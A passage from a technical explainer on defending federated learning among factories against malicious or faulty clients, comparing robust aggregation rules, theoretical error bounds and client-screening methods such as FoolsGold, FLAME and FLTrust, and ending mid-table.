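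Momentum requires the same clients to take part round after round, which factory federations have but phone federations usually lack. It cancels random noise but not lasting differences between plants' products and cameras. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls momentum the leading approach but warns that a client's past bad updates still count after it has become honest. With β = 0.9, the momentum of a factory that repairs its camera still contains 35 per cent of the old error ten rounds later. Yue and colleagues describe an attack adapted to momentum, which is harder to detect because it pushes at an angle to the accumulated direction instead of directly against it.

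### What the theorems guarantee

Yin and colleagues calculated how far the trained model can end up from the best one when a share α of n clients is bad and every client holds s images. For the trimmed mean, the error is of the order of

α/√s + 1/√(n·s)

The term with α is the harm from bad clients, and the other is the ordinary error from learning on a limited number of images. Provably, no method can do better than this. More images per client reduce the harm, but more clients reduce it only if the share of bad ones falls. The median adds a term of 1/s, so it does worse when clients have few images, but it tolerates more irregular data.

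These results assume that all images come from the same source, that every client holds equally many, and that the model is simple enough to have one best solution. For a neural network, the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the error stops falling. The theorems also leave out a factor that grows with the size of the network. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions, the error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which for ResNet-18 is a factor of about 3,300 in the worst case.

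Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients, where f is the number of bad clients, and honest updates that vary little compared with the true step they estimate. By the formula of Blanchard and colleagues, the typical deviation must be below 24 per cent of the step's length with one bad client among five, and below 15 per cent with one among 20. The true step shrinks as the model approaches its optimum, so the deviation eventually exceeds the limit.

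To compare rules on one scale, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a general definition. Let h be the average of the n − f honest updates and V their average squared distance from h. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its result always satisfies

‖result − h‖² ≤ κ · V

whatever the other f clients send. A smaller κ is better. If the honest updates are identical, V is zero and the rule must return them exactly. In the five-client example V is 0.022, so a κ of 1 allows an error of 0.15. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

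Bareilles and colleagues defined the smallest κ that works for a rule and narrowed its range for Krum. They also gave what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust at all. Their formulas give these ranges, with Multi-Krum keeping n − f updates:

| | 5 clients, 1 bad | 20 clients, 2 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Krum | between 1.0 and 7.8 | between 1.0 and 6.6 |
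| Multi-Krum | between 1.3 and 4.4 | between 0.5 and 2.6 |

Multi-Krum has the better guarantee in both cases, though with five clients the ranges overlap so much that Krum might have the lower κ.

Allouah and colleagues then showed what κ means for training. After T rounds of robust aggregation, the remaining slope of the honest clients' error satisfies

slope² ≤ 4κG² + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T)

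where G measures how much the honest clients' own slopes differ. If their data are alike, G is zero and the bad clients cannot stop the training. Otherwise some error may remain however long it runs. The theorem assumes that each client sends one exact training step per round, but clients in FedAvg make many passes through their images before reporting. A second theorem covers steps computed on small random batches, combined with momentum.

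The definition of Karimireddy and colleagues is similar, and centred clipping meets it when at most 10 per cent of the clients are bad. One bad factory in five exceeds that limit. Their proof has a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce, so the theorem shows how the error scales but gives little indication of its size. None of these theorems rules out a backdoor, since a small change in the model can be enough to plant one.

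### Which rule holds up best under attack?

Allouah and colleagues tested four aggregation rules against five attacks under the same conditions. They used handwritten digits, 17 clients (four of them bad) and momentum with β = 0.9. The honest clients had extremely uneven mixes of digits, which makes bad updates much harder to recognise. Without bad clients, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent accuracy.

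| Rule | Small deviations | Reversed average | Label flipping | Reversed sign | Worst result after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.3% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 68.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% | 28.0% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 57.9% | 75.3% |

The fifth attack, in which the bad clients copy an honest one, was never the most damaging. Under two of the attacks, Krum did no better than guessing among ten digits, which gives 10 per cent accuracy. The geometric median had the highest worst-case accuracy of the four rules. The figures are averages over five runs, and single runs sometimes differed by more than ten points. They also show the highest accuracy reached at any time in training, a point that a server could not identify without labelled test images.

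The last column shows the effect of nearest neighbour mixing, which the paper proposes applying before any of the rules. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself. When the bad update is −20, each honest update becomes 1.075 and the bad one becomes −4.25, so the median is 1.075, exactly the average of the honest updates. When the fifth client sends 0.95 instead, the median after mixing is 0.99, slightly worse than without mixing.

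Mixing raised the worst result of every rule to between 70 and 79 per cent. The proof does not explain this improvement. Its upper bound on the new κ is 8f/(n − f) times (κ + 1), which can be lower than the old κ only if there are more than nine clients for every bad one, and the experiment had about four.

Backdoors need a separate comparison because rules that protect overall accuracy may let them through. Ozdayi and colleagues divided clothing pictures among clients at random and made a tenth of the clients malicious. The malicious clients labeled sandals marked with a small plus sign as sneakers.

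| Rule | Marked sandals classified as sneakers | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 1% | 93.5% |
| Average | 100% | 93.4% |
| Average with norm bounding and noise | 100% | 93.2% |
| Median | 100% | 92.8% |
| Average with RLR | 0% | 92.9% |

Norm bounding failed because the malicious clients knew the limit and trained within it, without needing to enlarge their updates. On CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, four of them malicious, RLR reduced the backdoor's success from 88.6 to 9.0 per cent, close to the 6.6 per cent of an unattacked model. The threshold was 8, so at least 24 of the 40 clients had to agree on a direction. RLR did much worse against PoiCGAN on steel defects, where 40 per cent of the clients were malicious and used no trigger.

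More recent work has not identified a single best defence. Because no existing defence was safe against every attack, Yue and colleagues proposed that the server choose among several rules as training proceeds. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, that did 5 to 15 per cent more damage than earlier ones even against this combination. In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how one attack can make another more effective. If Krum repeatedly accepts small deviations, the shared model deteriorates, the honest clients' next updates become unusually large, and a cruder attack then succeeds. P V and colleagues observe in their 2026 survey that papers use different datasets, data splits and attacks, so accuracy figures cannot be compared across papers.

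### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

A robust rule introduces some error in every round, even when no client is bad. If the fifth factory in the example is honest and sends 0.95, the right answer is the average of all five, 1.05, but the median returns 1.00 and Krum returns 0.95. In the theory of Bareilles and colleagues, Krum's κ is likewise at least 0.82 with 20 clients and no bad ones, while the plain average's κ is zero.

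On the chip photographs of Lodge and colleagues, Krum lost 11 points of accuracy without an attack. The trimmed mean lost only about one point, but under attack FedAvg was still slightly more accurate than the trimmed mean.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger when some classes are rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which each class had half as many pictures as the one before, with 16 honest clients that each sent an update from a single picture. Three quarters of the pictures belonged to the two most common classes. Models trained with the median, geometric median or Krum learned only those two classes and never got above 75 per cent accuracy, because these methods treated updates from the rarer classes as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. On a production line, the rare classes are the defects. Updates that cover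 many pictures, as in FedAvg, make the failure less likely if most plants have examples of each defect.

Some rules that limit bad updates can also suppress honest ones when plants see different defects. Suppose that each of five honest plants has one defect type that no other plant sees, and that each type depends on one parameter, which that plant's update raises by 1 and the others leave unchanged. The average raises all five parameters by 0.2, and so does the geometric median. The median and the trimmed mean raise none of them, so the model learns none of the defects. Krum gives all five updates equal scores, so it adopts the one from the client with the lowest number and ignores the other four. RLR with θ = 3 lowers all five parameters by 0.2, because only one client votes on each, so the model unlearns every plant's defect.

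The convergence proof for RLR excludes such cases by assuming that fewer than a quarter of the votes fall below the threshold. If five clients voted at random, 62.5 per cent of the votes would fall below a threshold of 3. Even with similar clients, Ozdayi and colleagues found that RLR slows training. They avoided the slowdown by training with plain averaging first and switching RLR on once the model was nearly trained, which also removed a backdoor that attackers had already planted.

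## How many bad clients can a small group of factories survive?

Hegiste and colleagues report that manufacturing federations usually have two to four clients. At that size, a robust aggregation rule can tolerate at most one bad client. Differences between honest plants make even one hard to tolerate, because a plant with a rare product can look just like an attacker.

### How many clients each rule needs

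The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the number of clients, n, is large enough relative to the number of bad ones, f. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median need more than 2f clients, Krum and Multi-Krum need at least 2f + 3, and Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3. The table gives the largest f that meets each condition.

| Clients | Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | Krum, Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
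|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

With two factories, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong. If one sends +1 and the other −1, the median is their average. Allouah and colleagues note that no algorithm can give a guarantee once half the clients are bad. With three factories, the median withstands one bad client, but that client can move the result anywhere between the two honest values.

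With four factories, the median and the trimmed mean are identical, because both average the two middle values. Krum gives no guarantee, because it scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Suppose three honest factories send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and the bad one copies 1.3. The two matching updates score zero, so Krum selects 1.3 and discards the other two. A bad client that copies the same factory in every round can make the shared model follow that factory.

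Krum's guarantee also did not apply in the test of PoiCGAN. Liu and colleagues made 40 per cent of the clients malicious and combined ten updates per round. With four bad updates, Krum would have needed at least 11 in total. The attack's 75 per cent success rate under Krum therefore does not contradict the theorem.

### Why drawing clients at random adds risk

The number of bad updates may also have varied from round to round. If the server drew 10 of the 20 clients at random and 8 of the 20 were bad, some rounds had more than four bad updates. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 clients from 20. Exactly five of the chosen clients are bad in 56 × 792 = 44,352 of these, because there are 56 ways to pick 5 of the 8 bad clients and 792 ways to pick 5 of the 12 honest ones. The same calculation gives the other rows.

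| Bad clients among the 10 | Ways to draw them | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 60,038 | 32.5% |
| 4 | 64,680 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 44,352 | 24.0% |
| 6 | 13,860 | 7.5% |
| 7 or 8 | 1,826 | 1.0% |

Half or more of the updates would be bad in 60,038 of the 184,756 possible draws, or 32.5 per cent. That is about 49 of the 150 rounds in which the malicious clients were active, and no rule that only compares updates has a guarantee in those rounds. Krum's guarantee would fail in 67.5 per cent of rounds, because it can tolerate only three bad updates among ten.

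Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) show in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that sampling few clients per round is dangerous even when bad clients are rare. If one client in 20 is bad and the server draws a single client per round, the chance of never drawing the bad one in 100 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. They also derive a sample size that keeps the number of bad clients below a chosen limit in every round with high probability. With 8 bad clients in 20, 200 rounds and a required probability of 99 per cent, only sampling all 20 meets their condition. The condition is cautious, since any 17 of these clients would have an honest majority. Factories can avoid the sampling problem by all taking part in every round, as the four clients in the windshield study did.

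### When one member holds most of the images

The table of minimum counts treats all clients as equal, but servers often weight updates by the number of images. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested the effect of this weighting in small federations. The data were medical and the models were linear classifiers, but the numbers of clients were realistic for factories. One federation had four hospitals with heart-disease records, another had six regions with cancer records, and a third had six centres with images of skin lesions.

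One skin centre had 53.4 per cent of the training images, so a median weighted by image count always fell on that centre's value. The other five centres had no influence, even when all six were honest. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1 per cent with the weighted median and 74.3 per cent with weighted averaging.

Malkani also let the largest centre attack. Because an attack removes that centre's honest data from training, Malkani retrained the model without the centre and counted only the loss beyond that as attack damage. The damage was 25.1 points with the weighted median and 3.8 with the unweighted one. A server can still use image counts safely if it first chooses which updates to keep, counting every client equally, and then weights those updates by image count. With this order, the damage was 3.0 points for the trimmed mean and 1.7 for Multi-Krum.

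The robust rules helped less with four hospitals than on the two data sets with six clients. For the hospitals, with equal weights and averaged over the attacks and the choice of attacker, plain averaging reached 64.3 per cent accuracy, the median 64.4, the geometric median 64.1 and centred clipping 65.0. On the six-client sets, plain averaging lost about nine points under attack, and the robust rules lost between 1.5 and 5.5.

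A robust rule can block a bad client's update, but it cannot replace the honest data that client would have contributed. When one of the two largest heart hospitals attacked, the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost between 15.0 and 19.1 points because that hospital's honest data was missing, and at most 2.6 points because of the attack itself. Weighting hospitals by their number of patients helped in this case, because no hospital held more than half of the patients. The weighted versions of the three rules lost 4.6 to 4.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for weighted averaging.

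Small deviations reduced accuracy more under the median than under plain averaging. When one heart hospital shifted its values by one standard deviation, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median and by 0.3 points under plain averaging.

### When an honest plant looks like an attacker

Suppose four factories send 1, 1, 1 and 5 for one parameter. If the fourth factory is honest and makes a rare product, the right result is the average of all four, 2. If it is hostile, the right result is the average of the other three, 1. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 1.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other answer is wrong by more in one of the two cases.

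If four clients send 1, 1, 1 and 5 and one of them may be bad, a robust rule must return 1, not a compromise of 1.5. By the definition in the previous section, a rule that tolerates one bad client must return the honest clients' update exactly when they all send the same one, and the three clients that sent 1 might be the honest ones. The error is largest if the 5 is honest and one of the 1s is bad. The honest average is then 2.33, so returning 1 gives a squared error of 1.78. This is half the honest clients' average squared distance from their average, 3.56, so κ cannot be below 0.5 for any rule that tolerates one bad client in four.

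*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same argument for any number of clients. A rule set to tolerate two bad clients must ignore two honest ones if all the others agree, so a server that assumes too many bad clients can lose honest clients' updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves that two new rules keep their guarantee when the server overestimates the number of bad clients, provided that the assumed number still leaves an honest majority, but the bound on the error becomes looser. In a federation of six, a server set for two bad clients could discard the updates from both plants that make the same rare product.

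Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that no training method escapes this problem. Let δ be the share of bad clients, and let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared difference between an honest client's slope and the average honest slope. For every algorithm, there are clients within these limits for which the slope that remains after training satisfies

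expected slope² ≥ c · δ · ζ²

where c is a fixed constant. The paper writes this as Ω(δζ²). In words, the error that an algorithm cannot rule out grows in proportion to the share of bad clients and to the square of the honest differences. More rounds do not reduce it, because the server lacks the information to tell the cases apart.

In the example, let each factory's error be half the squared distance between the parameter and the value it sent. If all four are honest, ζ² is 3, and with δ = 1/4 the product δζ² is 0.75. At the compromise of 1.5, the slope of the average error has size 0.5, and its square, 0.25, is a third of δζ². If the rare plant sent 9 instead of 5, it would be twice as far from the others and the squared slope would be four times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a newer bound of this kind from just two honest clients whose error curves have different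 shapes and lowest points.

Large differences also reduce the share of bad clients that any method can survive. Suppose the average squared difference between honest slopes can be as large as G² plus B² times the squared average slope, where B measures how fast the clients diverge away from the optimum. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the share of bad clients cannot exceed 1/(2 + B²). With B = 0 the limit is a half. One bad factory in four is within the limit only if B² is at most 2, and one in three only if it is at most 1. A federation cannot easily check this, because, as *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) points out, the theory does not establish how G and B follow from the clients' data.

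Factories can avoid the lower bound if a single model can fit every plant's images perfectly. Every honest client's gradient is then zero at the optimum, so honest updates become more alike as training proceeds and a bad one is easier to spot. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that training then reaches the optimum if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With one bad client in four and c = 1, B² must be below 0.07. Large networks can often fit all their training images, but not if two plants label the same kind of mark differently.

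### Which honest clients lose influence

In practice, robust rules reduce the influence of unusual clients, whatever their size. Malkani measured this with equal weights and no attack. In the heart data, the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, sent the most unusual updates, and its influence was 49 to 66 per cent of an equal share. In the skin data, the largest centre sent the most unusual updates. The median and geometric median gave it less than half of an equal share, although it held most of the pictures, and gave the smallest centre about 1.6 times an equal share.

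The median was two points more accurate than plain averaging on the heart data and five points less accurate on the skin data. Krum scored 23.2 per cent on the skin data, compared with 49.6 for plain averaging. Centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on both sets with six clients.

If a rule permanently excludes a plant, that plant is no better off than one that never joined. Hospitals that stayed out of the federation lost up to 34.4 points of accuracy on their own heart patients.

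### Bucketing and mixing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing to keep robust rules from ignoring unusual clients. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the squared differences between honest inputs to the rule fall by half, but a bad client spoils its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can double.

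The experiments used groups of two on handwritten digits, with most clients holding only one or a few kinds of digit. In one test, 20 honest clients had few examples of the rarer digits. In another, five of 25 clients were bad and copied one honest client in every round, which gives that client's data too much influence.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | The same with bucketing | Copying attack | The same with bucketing |
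|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped every robust rule that had done badly, but none of them clearly beat plain averaging. The attack copies an honest client, which hardly harms an average, so the test does not show how much a scaled update could harm averaging.

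Bucketing cannot protect four factories. The number of groups must be more than twice the number of bad clients, and four clients in pairs make only two groups. The median of two group averages is the plain average of all four clients. In the example with 1, 1, 1 and 5, the result is 2 however the clients are paired. That is right if the last plant is honest, but if it sent 5 million instead, the result would be about 1.25 million. Six factories in pairs make three groups, just enough to tolerate one bad client.

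Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its closest neighbours, involves no randomness. Allouah and colleagues also tried bucketing in the test described in the previous section. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
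| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Bucketing worsened the geometric median's worst result. Allouah and colleagues attribute bucketing's weakness to its shuffling, which reduces the differences on average but gives up protection in the worst case. Mixing also gives Krum, the median and the geometric median the best order of error the lower bound allows, provided bad clients stay clearly below half. The trimmed mean already achieves this in theory without mixing, although mixing greatly improved it in the experiment.

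Mixing does not help the rare plant influence the median, though. With values of 1, 1, 1 and 5, mixing leaves each 1 unchanged and turns the 5 into 2.33, so the median is still 1.

### Letting rare plants back in

The server cannot tell from the four numbers whether the 5 comes from an honest client, so keeping rare plants requires other information. *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the clients' test images. A filter first sets aside the models that are farthest from the others. The clients then vote on whether to readmit them, based on the models' accuracy on the clients' own test images. The vote runs separately from the filter so that it does not delay the next round, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the models.

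On handwritten digits, the method was 7.98 points more accurate than FedAvg and 6.96 points more accurate than Multi-Krum. Against clients that had flipped labels, it kept out every malicious model and readmitted models from clients with unique data more than 90 per cent of the time. The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are bad.

The vote works only if the voters have suitable test images. If three steel plants have no images of rolled-in scale, a model that recognises it will not score better on their images, and it may score worse on the defects they do have. The method is therefore likely to help a plant with an unusual mix of familiar defects more than one with a defect that no other plant has.

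*Malicious or Benign?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of each update and its Shapley value, which is how much the model improves on average when a client joins each possible group of the others. With four factories there are only 15 groups to evaluate, so the calculation takes little compute. The method corrects harmful updates instead of discarding them, and it beat earlier robust rules under several attacks. It measures improvement by loss and accuracy, so the result again depends on whose images the test uses.

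If the partners mainly fear wrong labels, they may not need a robust aggregation rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when clients' data differ enough and bad clients can only change labels, plain averaging has the best possible order of error. A client that follows the training procedure but has wrong labels can do only limited damage, while a robust rule may discard updates from honest plants. The proof does not cover a software error that multiplies an update by a hundred, so the server would still need to limit the size of updates.

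### More bad clients than honest ones

If half or more of the clients may be bad, a server cannot guarantee one good model, but it may be able to guarantee a short list with at least one good model on it. This is called list-decodable learning. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, apply it to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models and repeats four steps:

1. It sends a randomly chosen model from the list to a randomly chosen client.
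2. The client trains the model and returns an update, which the server uses to add a new model to the list.
3. Every client votes for the model with the lowest error on its own validation images.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The list must be long enough for the honest clients' votes to keep a good model on it. Among q + 1 models, the one with the fewest votes has at most 1/(q + 1) of them. If the honest clients make up more than that share and all vote for the same model, that model stays on the list. The list therefore needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down, where γ is the honest share. That is two models if 60 per cent of the clients are bad and five if 80 per cent are. The server needs only a lower limit for γ, not its exact value.

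Liu, Shan and colleagues simulated 35 clients, 60 per cent of them bad, on handwritten characters in 62 classes. They tested LiD-FL, which keeps a list of models that the clients vote on. Under the worst of six attacks, the best model on the list reached 71 per cent accuracy, while FedAvg, the median, the geometric median and norm bounding all fell to 1 per cent or less. Against random noise, norm bounding reached 78 per cent and LiD-FL 71. LiD-FL's lowest result dropped to 60 per cent when the bad clients voted at random among the worse models instead of always for the worst.

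The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and that the model has a single best solution. The experiments also divided the images at random. Factories with different products would break the first assumption, and the honest vote might then split, with each honest plant voting for the model that suits its own defects. Liu, Shan and colleagues leave differing data to future work.

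The theorem also requires many clients for the vote to be reliable. If half the clients are honest and each judges a model correctly 95 per cent of the time, the formula requires 44 clients for a 95 per cent chance that the vote never fails in 200 rounds. That is far more than a manufacturing federation is likely to have. FedGuard, by Jiang and colleagues, withstood 90 per cent bad clients even with very uneven data, but it requires the server to hold a small set of correctly labelled images.

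## Can bad clients be identified and removed?

Robust aggregation limits the harm a bad client can do in one round, but the client stays in the federation and can do more harm in the next. Screening is meant to identify bad clients so that the partners can correct the fault or exclude the plant. It works best when several attackers behave alike, or when a trusted party holds correctly labelled images of the defect under attack. A lone attacker is much harder to tell from an honest plant with a rare product.

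### Comparing the clients with one another

FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to counter sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. In a factory setting, these could be plants that share a compromised supplier. In one of the paper's experiments, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit. When one malicious client joined with ones labelled as sevens, the model classified 35.9 per cent of ones as sevens. With two malicious clients, the figure rose to 96.2 per cent, because only one honest client held correctly labelled ones.

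FoolsGold gives each client a weight in five steps.

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It measures the cosine similarity of every pair of sums, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It subtracts each client's highest similarity to any other client from 1. Before this step, it lowers the similarity of a client that resembles a sybil much less than the sybils resemble each other.
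4. It divides all the results by the largest, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
5. It replaces each result a with ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

Suppose two of five factories are malicious and have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Step 3 gives 0.05 for the two malicious factories and 0.9 for the others, and step 4 turns these into 0.056 and 1. Step 5 turns 0.056 into −2.3, so both malicious factories get a weight of zero.

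Suppose the two clients are honest plants that roll the same steel on similar machines, with a similarity of 0.8. Step 4 gives each 0.22, the formula turns this into −0.75, and the server also ignores both.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on overlapping data with five sybils and ten honest clients, and the attack never succeeded on more than 1 per cent of the targeted images. However, the honest clients' data all overlapped to the same degree, and in that case step 4 restores everyone's weight. FoolsGold also stopped 990 sybils in a federation with ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, the most likely case in a federation of five factories, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

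*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) treats unusual updates as suspicious and combines three measures against backdoors. The server groups the updates by direction and drops those that point away from the majority. It then shortens unusually long updates and adds random noise to the combined model.

FLAME combines filtering, shortening and noise because each makes up for a weakness in the others. An attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update, so no filter can catch every malicious one. FLAME's filter is designed to remove only the updates that could do the most damage, and the noise is meant to remove what remains of the backdoor. Noise strong enough to do this alone would spoil the model's ordinary accuracy, but filtering and shortening the updates reduce the amount needed.

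Earlier filters sorted updates into a fixed number of groups, so an attacker could plant as many different backdoors as there were groups and probably get at least one in among the honest updates. FLAME uses a clustering program that does not fix the number of groups in advance. It assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Even with FLAME in place, the PoiCGAN attack succeeded on more than half of the power-line pictures it targeted.

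If two plants in a federation make the same product and a third makes a rare one, FoolsGold may drop the first two and FLAME may drop the third, although all three are honest. Both methods also need to see each client's update separately.

### Following each client over many rounds

Worker momentum combines a client's updates over many rounds, which makes a small, steady bias stand out from random variation. The server can also keep a history of each client's updates and use it to assess the client.

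*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced MUD-HoG, which uses a short and a long history of each client. The short history is the average of the client's last three updates, and the long history is the sum of all its updates. The server applies four tests in order.

1. It takes the median of all the short histories. A client whose short history points more than 90 degrees away from this median counts as an attacker that reverses its updates.
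2. It groups the remaining short histories and looks at the smaller group, which should contain clients that add noise and clients with poor images. It ranks them by their distance from the larger group's median and treats those beyond the widest gap as attackers.
3. It splits the long histories of the remaining clients into two groups and treats the smaller group as targeted attackers, such as label flippers.
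4. It ranks the clients that are left by the angle between their short history and the median. Those beyond the widest gap count as unreliable.

The server excludes the attackers and gives unreliable clients half their normal weight. It must classify a client as an attacker in two consecutive rounds before the decision is firm, which happens in round 4 at the earliest.

Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients on handwritten digits and clothing pictures. The unreliable clients had blurred half their images and trained on only 30 per cent of their data. When 27.5 per cent of the clients were malicious, the server identified reversed and noisy updates in round 4, label flippers between rounds 4 and 6, and unreliable clients in round 5 or 6. MUD-HoG had the highest accuracy in all 12 set-ups, but led the next best rule by at most 1.28 percentage points on digits and 1.47 on clothing.

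At most 19 of the 40 clients (47.5 per cent) were malicious, but this share overstates the difficulty of the test. Six added noise, five reversed their updates and eight flipped labels, so the largest group with a common aim was a fifth of the federation. The method does not cover backdoors.

A factory consortium would also face false alarms. Splitting clients into two groups always produces a smaller group, even if every client is honest. A plant that makes a rare product differs from the others in the same way in every round, so its history diverges from theirs over time, just as an attacker's does.

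The server can also watch each client's training error, or loss. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) propose calculating the relative change from one round to the next:

change = |loss now − previous loss| / previous loss

A very large change in a client's model may mean poisoning. Almost no change while the loss is still high may mean the client isn't really training. The server reduces a flagged client's weight for a set number of rounds and restores it if the client isn't flagged again.

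With five clients, one of them malicious, the method reached 84 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 41 per cent under FedAvg. The paper describes the attack as reporting false losses, but FedAvg does not use reported losses, so the malicious client must also have sent bad updates. A cleverer attacker could evade the method by reporting a smoothly falling loss. The method is better suited to accidental faults, since a plant whose camera has just failed has no reason to hide the jump in its loss.

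*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a reputation score based on how consistently it performs, how unusual its updates are and how its behaviour changes over time. Updates from trusted clients count fully, those from suspicious clients count partly and those from untrusted clients are ignored. The thresholds between these groups adjust to the progress of training and to recent attacks, and a client can regain trust.

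FLARE was tested on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 5 to 30 per cent of them malicious. The paper reports up to 16 per cent more robustness than earlier methods. One of the attacks tested mixes an honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small, constant drift that is too weak to notice in any single round.

### Checking updates against trusted images

In FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), the server computes its own update from a small, correctly labelled dataset and compares every client's update with it. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the two updates, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server scales each client's update to the same length as its own, then averages the scaled updates, weighted by trust score.

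With fewer than 100 trusted examples, FLTrust matched the accuracy of unattacked FedAvg when 40 to 60 per cent of the clients were malicious and knew the defence. On handwritten digits, its error rate was 4 per cent with 60 per cent of clients malicious. Cao and colleagues say the method requires a trusted set that does not differ too much from the clients' data as a whole.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, where the first helps it recognise scratches and the second helps it recognise rolled-in scale. The trusted set contains only scratches, so the server's own update is (1, 0).

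| Plant | Update | Trust score | Update after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest, mostly scratches | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 | (0.98, 0.20) |
| B, honest, only rolled-in scale | (0, 1) | 0 | ignored |
| C, hostile, reversed and enlarged | (−20, 0) | 0 | ignored |
| D, hostile, works against rolled-in scale | (1, −1) | 0.71 | (0.71, −0.71) |

The weighted average is (0.87, −0.18). FLTrust blocks C's crude attack, but it also ignores the only plant that specialises in rolled-in scale and lets D make the model worse at recognising that defect. If the trusted set covered both defects and the server's update were (1, 1), D would score 0 and B would score 0.71, and the weighted average would be (0.75, 0.80).

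In *FLAD*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train small neural networks on the server's clean updates to recognise honest updates, and reject those that do not match. They report that the method still works when the server's trusted dataset is only 0.5 per cent as large as the training data, or when its mix of classes is strongly biased. For the 1,260 steel images in the PoiCGAN test, 0.5 per cent would be about six images, one for each defect type.

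In loss-based clustering, the server runs each client's model on its trusted images, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. According to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server needs only one honest client and does not need to know how many clients are bad.

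Their argument is simplest if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let δ be the largest possible difference between a model's loss on the trusted images and its true loss. Then

true loss of the chosen model ≤ average true loss of the honest clients' models + 2δ

The bad clients do not appear on the right-hand side because a malicious model can be selected only if it does at least as well on the trusted images as the best honest model. If those images lack a defect type, however, a model can fail on that type without penalty, and δ is large.

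The experiments used ten clients, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. The table gives the average accuracy when the malicious clients flipped labels.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
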